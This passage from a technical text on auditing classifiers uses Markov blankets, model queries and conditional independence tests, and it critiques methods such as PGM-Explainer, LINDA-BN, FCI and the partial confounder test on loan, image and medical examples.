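For pooled data, the auditor can add a column that records which hospital each image came from and condition on it. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) uses such a label to account for unrecorded factors that are constant within a dataset. In the two-hospital example, conditioning on the hospital removes the gap between portable and other scanners. It cannot account for unrecorded factors that vary within a hospital, such as how ill each patient is. It also does not make several images of one patient independent, so the auditor may also need to shuffle scanner types by patient within each hospital.

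The independence test has to suit a categorical label. If the auditor numbers the hospitals from 1 to 20, partial correlation treats the numbers as quantities, although their order means nothing. *Discovery and Visualization of Nonstationary Causal Models (2015)* warns that partial correlation does not work well and uses the kernel test KCI instead, because the effect of such a label can take any form.

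A label also creates a deterministic relation, as the copied credit record did in the loan data. If each hospital has only one type of scanner, the test would find no dependence on scanner type given the hospital label, even if the classifier relied on marks that the scanner leaves in the image. Günther and colleagues avoid this by first testing recorded factors, such as scanner type, without the label, and then testing whether the label adds anything to the factors they found. This works only if no unrecorded difference between hospitals affects both the recorded factor and the variables under study. If hospitals with portable scanners also have sicker patients, and the table does not record illness, the false association returns. Data from those hospitals alone cannot show whether the classifier responds to the scanner or to the patients' illness.

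An auditor who can run the classifier may be able to avoid dependence between samples by drawing each test input independently from one fixed distribution. If the classifier handles each input separately, its predictions are also independent.

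## Learning a blanket by querying the model

An auditor who can run the classifier can also choose the distribution of its inputs, which removes several obstacles. Suppose the auditor of the lender's model sets each of the five columns by a separate coin flip. All 32 combinations are then equally likely, so the inputs have full support, and the only Markov boundary is the set of inputs the code uses. Home ownership (C) is no longer correlated with income (A), so the model approves a quarter of home owners and a quarter of everyone else. The two credit records (B and D) disagree in half of the queries, so the auditor can see which one the code uses. Effects that cancel in real data also no longer cancel. For example, a score equal to past debt minus current debt rises with past debt if the two vary independently.

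The five rules that fitted every record in the lender's data now have four different boundaries. One rule has {A, B}, one has {A, D}, two have {A, B, D}, and one has {A, B, D, E}. The two rules that share a boundary give different decisions when the credit records conflict.

But these answers apply to a population the auditor invented. Under the last of the five rules, the decision follows the coin flip (E) whenever the credit records conflict. In the auditor's queries, changing the coin flip alters half the decisions, while changing income alters only a quarter. Changing the coin flip alters no decisions among the lender's real applicants, because their records never conflict.

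### How PGM-Explainer works

Vu and Thai (2020), in *PGM-Explainer*, learn a Markov blanket from queries to a graph neural network. Such a network takes a graph as its input, for example accounts joined by the ratings they give each other, and repeatedly updates each node from its neighbours. PGM-Explainer explains one prediction at a time, such as the class of one node, called the target. It works as follows:

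1. **Perturb.** For each node, with probability p, replace its features with the average over all nodes. Run the network on the altered graph.
2. **Record.** Store two bits per node: whether step 1 replaced its features, and whether its own predicted class changed. Repeat both steps n times.
3. **Screen.** Test each node for dependence on the target, one pair at a time, and keep at most M of the most strongly dependent nodes.
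4. **Build.** Learn a Bayesian network over the target and the nodes that remain.

When the network classifies the whole graph, each node has only the first bit, and a separate variable records whether the graph's class changed. When it classifies a single node, the search can ignore distant parts of the graph, because a three-layer network, for example, carries information at most three steps.

The last step looks for the Bayesian network with the highest BIC score, which is

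log-likelihood − (log n / 2) · (number of parameters).

The second term penalises complicated networks. Trying every network would take too long, so the search uses hill climbing, making one small change at a time until the score stops improving.

Vu and Thai also offer a "no-child" constraint, which forbids arrows out of the target. In one of their examples, the blanket of a node C is {A, B, E}, but E belongs to it only because C and E are both parents of A. Under the constraint, all three nodes have arrows into C, so a reader can see the blanket at a glance, though the network has more arrows. To apply the constraint, PGM-Explainer first learns the network among the other nodes. It then prunes the target's list of candidate parents, much as Grow-Shrink does in its shrinking phase, and draws an arrow from each remaining candidate to the target.

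The constraint also means the screen needs to keep only the nodes that depend on the target. Without it, the screen must also keep every node that depends on one of those nodes, in case it is another parent of one of the target's children. Vu and Thai use only pairwise tests for the screen because conditioning would split the queries into many small groups.

The same procedure works on the loan model if a perturbation flips a column between 0 and 1. For an approved applicant with a 1 in every column and p = 0.5, the decision changes whenever the perturbation flips income or the first bureau's record.

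| Column | Decision changes if the column flips | Decision changes if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A, income | 100% | 50% |
| B, first bureau | 100% | 50% |
| C, D and E | 75% | 75% |

The screen keeps A and B, pruning removes neither, and the final network has arrows from both to the target. The second bureau's record can no longer substitute for the first, because the two columns flip independently.

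For node predictions, the second bit can make two nodes pass the screen for each other even if the network never passes information between them. This can happen when both depend on a third node, because their predicted classes will tend to change together. The pruning step can remove such a node, but only if the third node is on the list and there are enough queries.

### Why the screen can miss parity

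Vu and Thai prove that the screening step keeps the whole Markov blanket and that, with enough queries, the final network implies exactly the right independences. Both proofs assume that the sampled data have a perfect map, which requires faithfulness.

Parity violates faithfulness. Suppose a rule approves applicants who have either a high income or a clean record, but not both. The decision then changes only when exactly one of the two flips. If each input flips with probability p = 0.5, the decision changes half of the time whether or not income flips, and the same is true of every other input. The screen therefore discards all the inputs permanently, whereas Grow-Shrink tests rejected inputs again after each addition.

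An auditor can avoid this exact failure by choosing another p. With p = 0.3, the decision changes in 70% of the queries that flip income and 30% of the others. But the gap between these rates shrinks quickly as the parity rule includes more inputs, and with five inputs it is only 2.6 percentage points. Detecting a gap of that size takes roughly 7,000 queries, more than the 400 to 4,000 that Vu and Thai used.

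### Accuracy on graphs with planted patterns

Vu and Thai tested PGM-Explainer on six artificial graphs, each made by attaching small patterns, such as a five-node "house", to a larger base graph. A node's class depends on its position in its pattern, and the correct explanation is defined as the other nodes in that pattern. They compared PGM-Explainer with SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs, and GNNExplainer, which learns a weight for each connection.

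The sixth set is designed so that no single neighbour determines a node's class. PGM-Explainer scored 0.953 on it, SHAP 0.741 and GNNExplainer 0.612. *Distill n' Explain* (Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of 0.999 on the same set for a baseline that never runs the model and ranks nodes only by how strongly paths of up to three steps connect them to the target. PGM-Explainer's score is therefore weak evidence that it can handle inputs that matter jointly.

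| Set | SHAP | GNNExplainer | PGM-Explainer | Connections only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.947 | 0.729 | 0.965 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.926 | 0.981 |
| 3 | 0.872 | 0.741 | 0.885 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.884 | 0.862 | 0.954 | 0.959 |
| 5 | 0.641 | 0.842 | 0.878 | 0.904 |
| 6 | 0.741 | 0.612 | 0.953 | 0.999 |

The GNNExplainer column gives the results Vu and Thai obtained with the default settings. GNNExplainer's developers had reported higher figures for four of the sets, from 0.836 to 0.948.

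A method that ignores the model cannot explain it, so high accuracy on these sets is weak evidence for any method. The underlying problem is that the planted pattern determines the label, but a trained network may need only part of that pattern to make its prediction. Vu and Thai noticed this, and precision rose on three sets when they let PGM-Explainer return fewer nodes. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) reject planted explanations for this reason and score explanations only against the model's behaviour.

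The description of the experiments also has a gap. In five of the six datasets, every node has the same features, so replacing a feature's value with its average changes nothing. Vu and Thai mention that they implemented other kinds of perturbation and presumably used one of them on these datasets.

### Bitcoin accounts and handwritten digits

Two real datasets record how members of Bitcoin trading platforms rate one another. The network predicts whether an account is trustworthy, and an account in the explanation counts as wrong if it did not rate the account being classified or rated it negatively. With three accounts per explanation, PGM-Explainer had a precision of 0.873 on the Alpha platform and 0.833 on the OTC platform. SHAP's precision was 0.537 and 0.607 respectively, and GNNExplainer's was 0.375 and 0.385.

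Pereira and colleagues found that this test had included only the target's direct neighbours as candidates, although the network had three layers and could use nodes up to three steps away. They repeated the test with the direct neighbours and again with all nodes within three steps.

| Candidates | Method | Alpha | OTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct neighbours | GNNExplainer | 86.3% | 83.3% |
| Direct neighbours | PGM-Explainer | 87.3% | 83.3% |
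| Up to three steps away | GNNExplainer | 80.1% | 82.4% |
| Up to three steps away | PGM-Explainer | 67.0% | 63.0% |

PGM-Explainer and GNNExplainer perform almost equally when both choose from the same direct neighbours, so most of PGM-Explainer's original lead probably came from restricting its candidates to those neighbours. With the wider set of candidates, PGM-Explainer does clearly worse.

For a third test, Vu and Thai converted images of handwritten digits into graphs of small regions. Ten people scored explanations for 48 correctly classified digits on a scale of 0 to 10, according to how important the highlighted regions seemed to the prediction. PGM-Explainer scored well above SHAP and a simple gradient method. The raters could not see what the network used, so their scores measure whether an explanation looks reasonable to a person. A correct explanation would look bad if the network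 relied on a strange feature.

### Later tests of PGM-Explainer

Later results for PGM-Explainer are mixed. In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) measured the overlap between the returned nodes and a planted explanation, where 1 is a perfect match. PGM-Explainer scored 0.133 on each of two types of network. Choosing nodes at random scored 0.148 on the first and 0.075 on the second, and the best method scored 0.324 and 0.383.

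Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) ran a more informative test in *BAGEL*, giving the model a reason to use the planted evidence. They took nodes that a network had misclassified in a graph of scientific papers, connected each one to ten training nodes of the correct class, and retrained the network. If the network then classified the node correctly, it had probably used the new connections. PGM-Explainer recovered between 22% and 38% of the new connections, depending on the type of network, and GNNExplainer recovered between 67% and 100%.

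PGM-Explainer did much better when Rathee and colleagues kept only the selected inputs, randomised the rest and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. It came second or tied for first in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and network. The two results are compatible. If ten connections all support the same class, a few may be enough to produce the prediction, and removing any one makes little difference. So an explanation can be sufficient for one decision but omit most of what the model uses, which is a serious limitation for an auditor who wants a complete list.

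Computation time is another limitation. Pereira and colleagues could not run PGM-Explainer on a large citation graph because a single explanation took up to an hour. Their own method is much faster because it trains one simple surrogate network to imitate the original and then explains the surrogate. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) objects that such explanations are faithful to the surrogate rather than to the original network. The objection also applies to the Bayesian network that PGM-Explainer fits to its queries.

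### LINDA-BN

Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models*, developed a similar method for ordinary tables, called LINDA-BN. It starts from one case, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1:

1. Make 300 altered copies of the case. In each copy, draw every feature uniformly from within 0.1 of its original value.
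2. Run the model on the copies and record the predicted classes.
3. Sort the values of each feature into four bins at the quartiles.
4. Learn a Bayesian network of the features and the class by hill climbing.
5. Return the whole network if it has at most ten nodes, and otherwise only the Markov blanket of the class.

Moreira and colleagues then use the network to judge how far to trust the prediction. They call it high-confidence if features have arrows into the class and the class has a probability near 1. If the most probable class in the network differs from the model's prediction, they call this a contrast effect. If the classes match but the probability in the network is much lower, they call the prediction uncertain. They call it unreliable if the class is independent of every feature.

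The last of these rules conflicts with the high-confidence rule. If a case lies far from any decision boundary, all 300 copies get the same class. That class has a probability of 1, but it is independent of every feature because it never varies.

Moreira and colleagues tested the rules on neural networks they trained on two medical datasets. The diabetes network was 74% accurate. The table shows the rules' ratings of that network's predictions on the test set.

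| Prediction | High confidence | Contrast effect | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, diabetes | 76% | 18% | 6% |
| Correct, no diabetes | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Wrong, diabetes | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Wrong, no diabetes | 86% | 0% | 14% |

They conclude that contrast effects and uncertainty usually point to misclassifications. The table gives limited support for this, because most wrong predictions were still rated high-confidence. Missed cases of diabetes received that rating more often than correctly detected ones. The ratings also depend on the range of the perturbation. About 92% of the diabetes cases were rated high-confidence with a very small range, but just over 10% were when the range reached half of each feature's scale.

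The range also limits what the blanket means. A feature outside the blanket is at most irrelevant within 0.1 of this case, although Moreira and colleagues call it completely irrelevant to the classification. Suppose a lender requires an income of 30,000, and incomes run from 0 to 100,000. For an applicant who earns 60,000, the copies have incomes between 50,000 and 70,000, so income never changes the decision and stays out of the blanket.

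### Arrows between independent inputs

LINDA-BN samples each feature independently, so its data contain no relationships between features. Its networks can still contain arrows between features, and Moreira and colleagues advise users with a doubtful prediction to check whether the relationships between features justify the class. Glucose and insulin may be closely related in patients, but an arrow between them in a LINDA-BN network cannot reflect that relationship.

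A search can add such an arrow between two features because it has drawn the arrows between them and the class in the wrong direction. If the model's output depends on both features, they become dependent once the class is known, for the same reason that income and credit record did among declined applicants. A search that draws arrows from the class to both features, instead of from the features to the class, then has to add an arrow between the features to represent this dependence.

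In the published breast cancer example, the blanket consists of six of the 30 features, all with arrows into the class, although the class is almost certain. Moreira and colleagues describe the BIC score as a common basis for the search. With four bins each, six parents have 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations of values, so the BIC penalty is about 11,700. The log-likelihood of 300 yes/no outcomes can improve by at most 300 × ln 2, or about 208. Under BIC, this network would therefore always score worse than one with no arrows into the class. The search must have used a more lenient score or different settings, and some of the six arrows may be spurious.

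### Changing one input at a time

An auditor who can query the model may not need a blanket. The auditor can compare the model's output before and after changing one input, with the others held fixed. If the outputs differ, these two queries prove that the model uses that input, without assuming faithfulness or running a significance test.

Querying the model after flipping one input at a time detects parity, because flipping any input in the rule reverses the decision. In a table of 100 yes/no columns, one applicant and 100 copies, each with a different column flipped, are enough to identify every input in a parity rule of any size.

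If changing an input leaves the output unchanged, the input may still matter for other applicants. Suppose a model approves an applicant only if 20 yes/no inputs all equal 1, and the auditor draws each input as a fair coin. Flipping one input changes the decision only if the other 19 all equal 1, which happens on average once in 2¹⁹ = 524,288 trials. The auditor needs about 1.6 million trials per input for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. After 1,000 trials without a change, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that flipping the input changes the decision in at most about 0.3% of cases drawn this way.

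Blanket learning on the same queries would do no better, because a table of a million random applicants would contain about one approval. The problem is which applicants the auditor queries. If the auditor drew each input as 1 with probability 0.95, flipping an input would change the decision in 38% of trials, but the auditor would have to guess that high values matter. A single approved applicant from the lender's records is more useful. Flipping each of that applicant's 20 inputs in turn reverses the decision every time, so 20 more queries show that the model depends on all of them.

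Combining records with queries also works well when the auditor knows nothing about the rule. The auditor picks an approved and a declined applicant who differ in 16 columns, gives the declined applicant eight of the approved applicant's values, and runs the model. If the decision changes, the auditor next tries only four of those eight. If not, the auditor keeps the eight and adds four more. After four queries, the auditor has two applicants who differ in one column and get different decisions, which proves the model uses that column.

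Changing one input at a time can still miss inputs that back each other up. If the lender's model needs only one clean credit record and an applicant has two, changing either record alone has no effect. Randomly changing several inputs at once, as PGM-Explainer does, can reveal both. For an approved applicant with p = 0.5, the decision changes in 75% of the queries that flip the first record and 50% of those that don't.

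### Inputs that never occur

Changing one input at a time and perturbing inputs independently can both produce cases unlike any in the training data. No applicant in the training data had two credit records that disagreed, so the model's decision about such an applicant may be an accident of training. That decision could still matter later, for example if one bureau's data feed failed and conflicting records began to appear.

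Several evaluations try to keep altered inputs realistic. Rathee and colleagues draw replacement values from the features' distribution in the real data and write that this keeps the altered cases in the original distribution. Each value is realistic on its own, but it may not fit the values around it. Nerini and colleagues copy values from a typical real case of another class, one feature at a time, until the prediction changes, so the altered case combines values from two real cases. Agarwal and colleagues left out their stability test for molecules because plausible alterations are hard to generate.

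Fully realistic replacements would have to preserve the relationships between inputs, which brings back the difficulties that independent draws removed. If the two credit records always agree, a realistic change must alter both, so the auditor again cannot tell which one the code reads. The auditor therefore has to choose between varying the inputs separately and testing only combinations that occur in the population.

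### When blanket learning is still useful

Direct queries are usually better than a blanket search for testing whether the code reads a particular column, if the auditor can set that column. But many auditors have only logged data. The lender may refuse access, charge for each query, or have replaced the model since it made the disputed decisions.

An auditor cannot set some other properties directly, even with full access to the model. For example, an auditor can measure the symmetry of a lesion in a photograph, but symmetry is not an input column they can change, and editing the image to change it may also alter the lesion's colour or outline.

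Blanket learning also suits questions about realistic inputs. A regulator may want to know what information accounts for last year's decisions, rather than how the code would treat applicants who do not exist. For the lender, that information is income and either one of the two credit records, under any of the five rules.

An auditor who has both records and query access can use a lenient blanket search to propose candidate inputs, then confirm them by changing each one directly and checking whether the model's decision changes. If changing a candidate never changes a decision, that candidate stays unconfirmed, and the auditor should report how many applicants the queries covered.

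## Testing image classifiers on features that people can name

A Markov blanket of pixels explains very little about an image classifier. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and the Markov boundary of a neural network's score can include nearly all of them. Neighbouring pixels are also almost copies of one another. Even a short list of pixels would be hard to interpret, because the same pixel can show a wing in one photograph and the sky in another.

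Audits of image classifiers often test named features, such as the symmetry of a skin lesion or the colour of a bird's throat, which a person annotates or a program computes from the image. But a table of named features leaves out most of the classifier's input, so the proof that the Markov boundary equals the set of inputs the classifier uses does not apply. A listed feature can enter the boundary as a proxy for an unlisted one.

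### Testing a feature against the prediction, given the label

Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, propose a test that needs only the feature X, the prediction Ŷ and the label Y. It relies on Reichenbach's common cause principle, which holds that if two variables are dependent, either one causes the other or a third variable causes both. The argument has three steps:

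1. The prediction cannot cause the feature, because the network computes the prediction after the image exists.
2. In their causal model of supervised learning, only the label can affect both the feature and the prediction. The test therefore conditions on the label.
3. If the feature and the prediction are still dependent, the feature must affect the prediction.

The auditor does not need the network's weights or a way to change the feature, so the test also suits properties that are hard to edit on their own, such as a lesion's symmetry.

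In the first experiment, a small network learns to distinguish images of a box from images of a cross, with random noise added to every pixel. Seven patterns of two by three pixels appear in every box and in no cross, so any one of them is enough to identify the class. The network has a single filter of that size, so it can look for only one pattern. The filter's weights show which one, so the correct answer is known.

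All seven patterns correlate almost perfectly with the network's output, with r² between 0.978 and 1. Once the label is known, only the pattern that matches the filter is still dependent on the output (p < 0.001). The p-values for the other six range from 0.384 to 0.980.

The test has to use the network's score here, because its predicted class is always correct and so cannot vary once the label is known. If the test used the predicted class, every feature would appear unused.

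### Objects, sparrows and skin lesions

The second experiment uses MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. Reimers and colleagues tested two published classifiers, ML-GCN and SRN, with the kernel approximation RCoT at a significance level of 0.001. The table lists the number of classes for which each feature was relevant.

| Feature of the object | ML-GCN | SRN |
|---|---|---|
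| Area | 73 | 69 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Top or bottom half | 25 | 32 |
| Direction from the centre | 24 | 31 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Left or right half | 1 | 1 |

Chance alone would produce about 0.08 false positives per row. The low counts for horizontal position make sense for ML-GCN, because its training images were randomly flipped from left to right. Area tested as irrelevant for seven classes, including toasters and hairdryers. Those two each appear in fewer than 75 images, compared with an average of 1,267 per class, so the test may have had too little data for them.

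The third experiment tests whether a bird classifier distinguishes white-crowned from white-throated sparrows as ornithologists do, by the yellow lores (patches between the eye and the bill) and the white throat markings. Neither the area nor the colour of either marking was significant, with p-values from 0.330 to 0.446. Reimers and colleagues conclude that the network does not use these markings, and note that networks often rely on features people find hard to interpret.

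This conclusion is too strong for 120 images. As a rough guide, Fisher's Z test with that many images reaches 80% power only for partial correlations of about 0.25 or more. The test can also miss a dependence however many images are used. Suppose the network's output depends only on whether yellow lores are present, and one species always has them while the other never does. Their presence is then constant once the species is known, so the test would find no dependence.

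The last experiment tested whether a prize-winning skin-lesion classifier depends on the number of perpendicular axes about which a lesion's outline is nearly symmetric. This number was significant for the score for seborrheic keratosis, a benign growth (p = 0.022), but not for the melanoma score (p = 0.632). The melanoma result is surprising because dermatologists use asymmetry to recognise melanoma.

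### Features that vary together within a class

The argument from Reichenbach's principle requires that nothing except the label affects both the feature and the rest of the network's input. The original loan model, which does not use home ownership, shows what happens when this is false. With the repayment probabilities from the earlier example, its decisions are as follows.

| Applicants | Approved, home owners | Approved, others |
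|---|---|---|
| Those who repay | 64% | 11% |
| Those who do not repay | 9% | 1% |

Income is related to home ownership even among applicants who repay, so home ownership and the decision are strongly dependent given the label. The test would therefore wrongly indicate that the model uses home ownership. Conditioning on income would remove this dependence.

Reimers and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the input consists of the tested feature and all features independent of it. When the tested feature is home ownership, income is neither. They accept that the test also flags any feature that contains a relevant feature or is an invertible function of one, and they leave separating redundant features to future work. But home ownership and income are only correlated, which is a much more common situation.

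The box-and-cross images come close to satisfying the assumption, since only independent pixel noise varies within a class. Photographs do not, because an object low in the frame is often nearer the camera and therefore larger. Vertical position was relevant for 51 classes, but some of those results may reflect area instead. The auditor could check this by adding area to the conditioning set.

In a later study from the same group in Jena, *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues (2023) tested two models that predict from drone images whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest. The outputs of both models depended on the diameter of the cauliflower's head, conditional on the label, even though leaves hide the head in the images. The models must therefore respond to something visible that is related to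 head size. Penzel and colleagues interpret this as the models inferring the diameter, but the test would give the same result if the models used some other sign of growth and had no representation of the head.

One of the two models was also dependent on the recording date and image brightness. These features share information, probably because the weather differed between dates, so the test cannot show whether the model responds to both. It is safer to conclude from a positive result that the feature carries information, beyond the label, about something the model uses.

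### The 2021 study of skin-lesion classifiers

Dermatologists use the ABCD rule to score lesions on asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures (patterns visible under a skin microscope). In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* (2021), Reimers, Penzel and colleagues asked whether neural networks use the same features. They tested 23 outputs: nine from melanoma models, six from keratosis models and eight from an ensemble that scores eight types of lesion.

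They tested each output with partial correlation, a test based on decision trees, and HSIC, a kernel test. They counted a feature as used if at least two of the three tests were significant at the 1% level. Four features served as controls because they should carry little or no useful information: the lesion's orientation, its symmetry about a random axis, the image's number in the archive, and the digit that a handwriting classifier assigns to the lesion's outline. The counts below come from the study's detailed results.

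| Feature | Melanoma models (9) | Keratosis models (6) | Ensemble outputs (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random symmetry | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Image number | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Digit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Colour | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Colourful patches | 9 | 5 | 8 |

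The counts in the study's text differ slightly from those in its detailed results. The text reports two positives for the control features, while the detailed results show three. For dermoscopic structures, the text reports one melanoma model and four keratosis models, while the detailed results show no melanoma models and three keratosis models.

The asymmetry result is the reverse of the one from 2020. In the later study, all the melanoma models depend on asymmetry and none of the keratosis models do, although all of these models follow the same published design as the 2020 classifier. The later study retrained the models and used different images and tests, so the p-value of 0.022 from 2020 should carry little weight.

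The most worrying result is that all but one of the 23 outputs depended on the area of the colourful patches, which are stickers beside the lesion in some images. Every image with a patch shows a benign lesion, so a network could learn to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is benign.

A dependence on age is harder to interpret. The networks receive only the image, and Reimers and colleagues suggest that the networks could estimate age from signs such as body hair. But age may also affect the lesion itself. If so, a network that used only the lesion would still depend on age given the label, and it would be wrong to call this a bias. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful features are not independent of one another, so they chose a border score that does not grow with the lesion's area, but they did not condition on other features.

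They also applied HSIC in a way that can reject a true null hypothesis. They subtracted each class's average from the feature and the prediction, pooled the classes, and compared the result with shuffles of the whole dataset. Subtracting averages does not remove differences in spread between classes. Suppose that in one class the feature and the prediction are each always 1 above or below their averages, and in another class each is always 3 above or below, with all the signs independent. The feature and the prediction are then independent within each class. In the pooled data, however, a deviation of 3 in one always comes with a deviation of 3 in the other, and a kernel test can detect this dependence. Shuffling only within classes would avoid this problem.

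Results on the control features suggest that this may matter in practice. Each test ran 92 times on these features, so we would expect about one false positive per test at the 1% level. Partial correlation gave one positive, the tree test four and HSIC 12. For dermoscopic structures, HSIC was significant for 20 outputs and partial correlation for four. Reimers and colleagues suggest that lesions with many structures are harder to classify but don't look more like any one class. Differences in spread between classes could also produce this pattern.

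### Searching for hidden common causes with FCI

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2025), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, start from the problem that the 2020 test assumes away. An auditor can never be sure that a list of named features is complete, so a hidden factor may affect both a listed feature and the prediction. They use fast causal inference (FCI), a constraint-based search that allows for such factors. It works on a table of the named features and the prediction:

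1. Connect every pair of variables.
2. Remove the connection between two variables if some set of the others makes them independent.
3. Use the pattern of independences, especially at colliders, to work out which ends of the remaining connections should have arrowheads.

The auditor also tells the algorithm that the prediction cannot cause any feature of the image. A connection between a feature Z and the prediction then has one of three forms.

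| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z affects the prediction, directly or through other variables |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z does not affect the prediction, but a hidden factor affects both |
| Z o→ Ŷ | Z may affect the prediction, but a hidden common cause could also explain the dependence |

Sani and colleagues illustrate the method with artificial images that contain circles, triangles, horizontal bars and vertical bars. The label makes both kinds of bar more likely, and a vertical bar makes a horizontal bar more likely. Circles and horizontal bars both make triangles more likely. A network detects the shapes, and a logistic regression uses the network's output to predict the label with 77.89% accuracy.

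The regression gives circles and triangles weights of 0.09 and 0.07, compared with 1.56 for horizontal bars and 1.28 for vertical bars. With an intercept of −1.83, the predicted class is 1 only when both bars are present, and circles and triangles never change it. They do change the score slightly, so the experiment examines the predicted class rather than the score.

They then removed the horizontal bar from the table to simulate an auditor who had not thought of it. FCI marked the vertical bar as a possible cause of the prediction and joined the triangle to the prediction with a double-headed arrow. Both results are correct. Triangles are associated with the prediction only because horizontal bars affect both the triangles and the prediction.

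Circles affect triangles, so if triangles affected the prediction, circles should be associated with it too. Circles are not associated with the prediction, so triangles do not affect it. This inference assumes faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel. If circles were also missing from the table, FCI would not have this evidence about triangles.

The simulation's published probabilities imply that, among images with label 1, the classifier predicts 1 for about 83% of those with a triangle and 52% of those without. The 2020 test would therefore indicate that the classifier uses triangles.

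A search for the Markov boundary would do worse. Triangles belong to the boundary because they carry information about the omitted horizontal bar. Circles also belong to it, because their presence changes what can be inferred from a triangle. Among images with a vertical bar and a triangle, the classifier predicts 1 for about 95% of those without a circle and 91% of those with one. The boundary therefore contains all three remaining shapes, although the predicted class depends on only one of them.

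### Birds and chest X-rays

Sani and colleagues also applied FCI to two real classifiers. A single run can be unstable, so they repeated the search on random resamples of the data (bootstrap samples) and counted how often each feature appeared as a cause or possible cause of the prediction.

| | Birds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 3,538 | 240 |
| Classes | 9 groups of species | pneumonia or not |
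| Classifier's accuracy | 86.57% | 74.55% |
| Named features | 26 | 7 |
| Bootstrap samples | 50 | 100 |
| Significance level | 5% | 1% |
| Most stable features | wing shape, wing pattern, tail shape | atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration, effusion (fluid around the lung) |

These features are plausible, and they are more specific than pixel-based explanations. Sani and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that highlight parts of an image, on the same classifiers, but highlighting a wing does not show whether its shape or its pattern matters.

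The stability counts combine definite causes with possible ones, so they do not rule out hidden common causes. In the X-ray study, even the three most stable features were marked as definite causes in only some of the samples.

The choice of X-rays also makes the features hard to separate. Half of the images show pneumonia, and the other half come from patients whose reports listed no findings, so all seven findings occur only in pneumonia images. Any feature of pneumonia that the network detects will therefore be associated with all seven, whichever ones it uses. The full collection has more than three images per patient on average, so some of the 240 images may come from the same person. If they do, resampling images one at a time would overstate the stability.

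The main difficulty in the bird study is the number of categories. The search conditioned on up to four attributes at once. If each has five values, they form 625 groups, with fewer than six images per group. Under the rule of five records per degree of freedom, testing a fifth attribute against nine classes would need about 100,000 images. Many tests therefore had little power, so a missing connection is weak evidence that the classifier ignores an attribute.

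Sani and colleagues require that no named feature determine another. If a table recorded wing length in both centimetres and inches, FCI would remove both features' connections to the prediction, just as the one-at-a-time test discards both credit records. If one feature determined another but not the reverse, as exact length determines whether a wing is "long" or "short", FCI would remove the coarser feature's connection to the prediction, even if the classifier responded only to whether the wing was long or short.

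The bird data originally had 312 yes/no attributes, including separate columns for solid, spotted, striped and multi-coloured backs. Sani and colleagues merged each such group of columns into one attribute to make the search faster and the data less fragmented. Merging also removes the redundancy of one-hot codes. The auditor has to make such choices before the search, and they affect what the search can find.

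### The partial confounder test

Medical researchers have developed a similar test for a narrower purpose. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, wants to know whether a suspected nuisance variable, such as a patient's movement in a brain scanner, influences a model's predictions. The null hypothesis is the one from the 2020 test, that the prediction is independent of the variable given the label. The main difference is how the test computes its p-value:

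1. Model the distribution of the nuisance variable given the label.
2. Generate many reorderings of the nuisance variable that fit this distribution, so that each keeps the variable's relationship with the label but breaks any further link with the prediction.
3. Compare the r² between the prediction and the real variable with the r² for the reordered versions.

This is a form of conditional randomisation that reorders the observed values instead of drawing new ones. Like other tests of that kind, it makes no assumption about the distribution of the predictions. It also avoids the problem with pooled shuffles if the model in the first step is accurate. Because r² measures linear association, the test can miss other kinds of dependence.

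An earlier version, *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (2021), reports simulations of the test's power. With 1,000 cases, the test detected a nuisance variable that explained about 4% of the variance in the predictions at least 94% of the time. With 100 cases, the variable had to explain about 12% of the variance for the test to detect it 75% to 98% of the time. The false positive rate stayed near the chosen level except when the data were extremely far from normally distributed.

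Spisak then tested models that predict autism from brain scans. The original model's predictions depended on movement in the scanner even after accounting for diagnosis (p < 0.0001). A standard correction subtracts from each brain feature the part that movement predicts linearly. With this correction, the r² between movement and the predictions rose from 0.111 to 0.359, the correlation changed sign, and the model became much less accurate. Another correction, COMBAT, left no detectable dependence on movement. Neither method fully removed differences between scanning centres.

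A companion test, the full confounder test, swaps the roles of the label and the nuisance variable. It checks whether the prediction carries any information about the label once the nuisance variable is known. For the model with the failed correction, the test found no significant evidence that it does (p = 0.1). *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features* applies both tests to models built from UK Biobank data.

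The partial test has the same weakness as the 2020 test. If people with more severe autism move more in the scanner and also have different brain connectivity, the output of a model that responds only to connectivity will still depend statistically on movement given the diagnosis. That false alarm may be acceptable to a researcher who wants a warning about possible bias, but an auditor who accuses a developer of using a protected attribute needs stronger evidence.

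### Changing one property of an image

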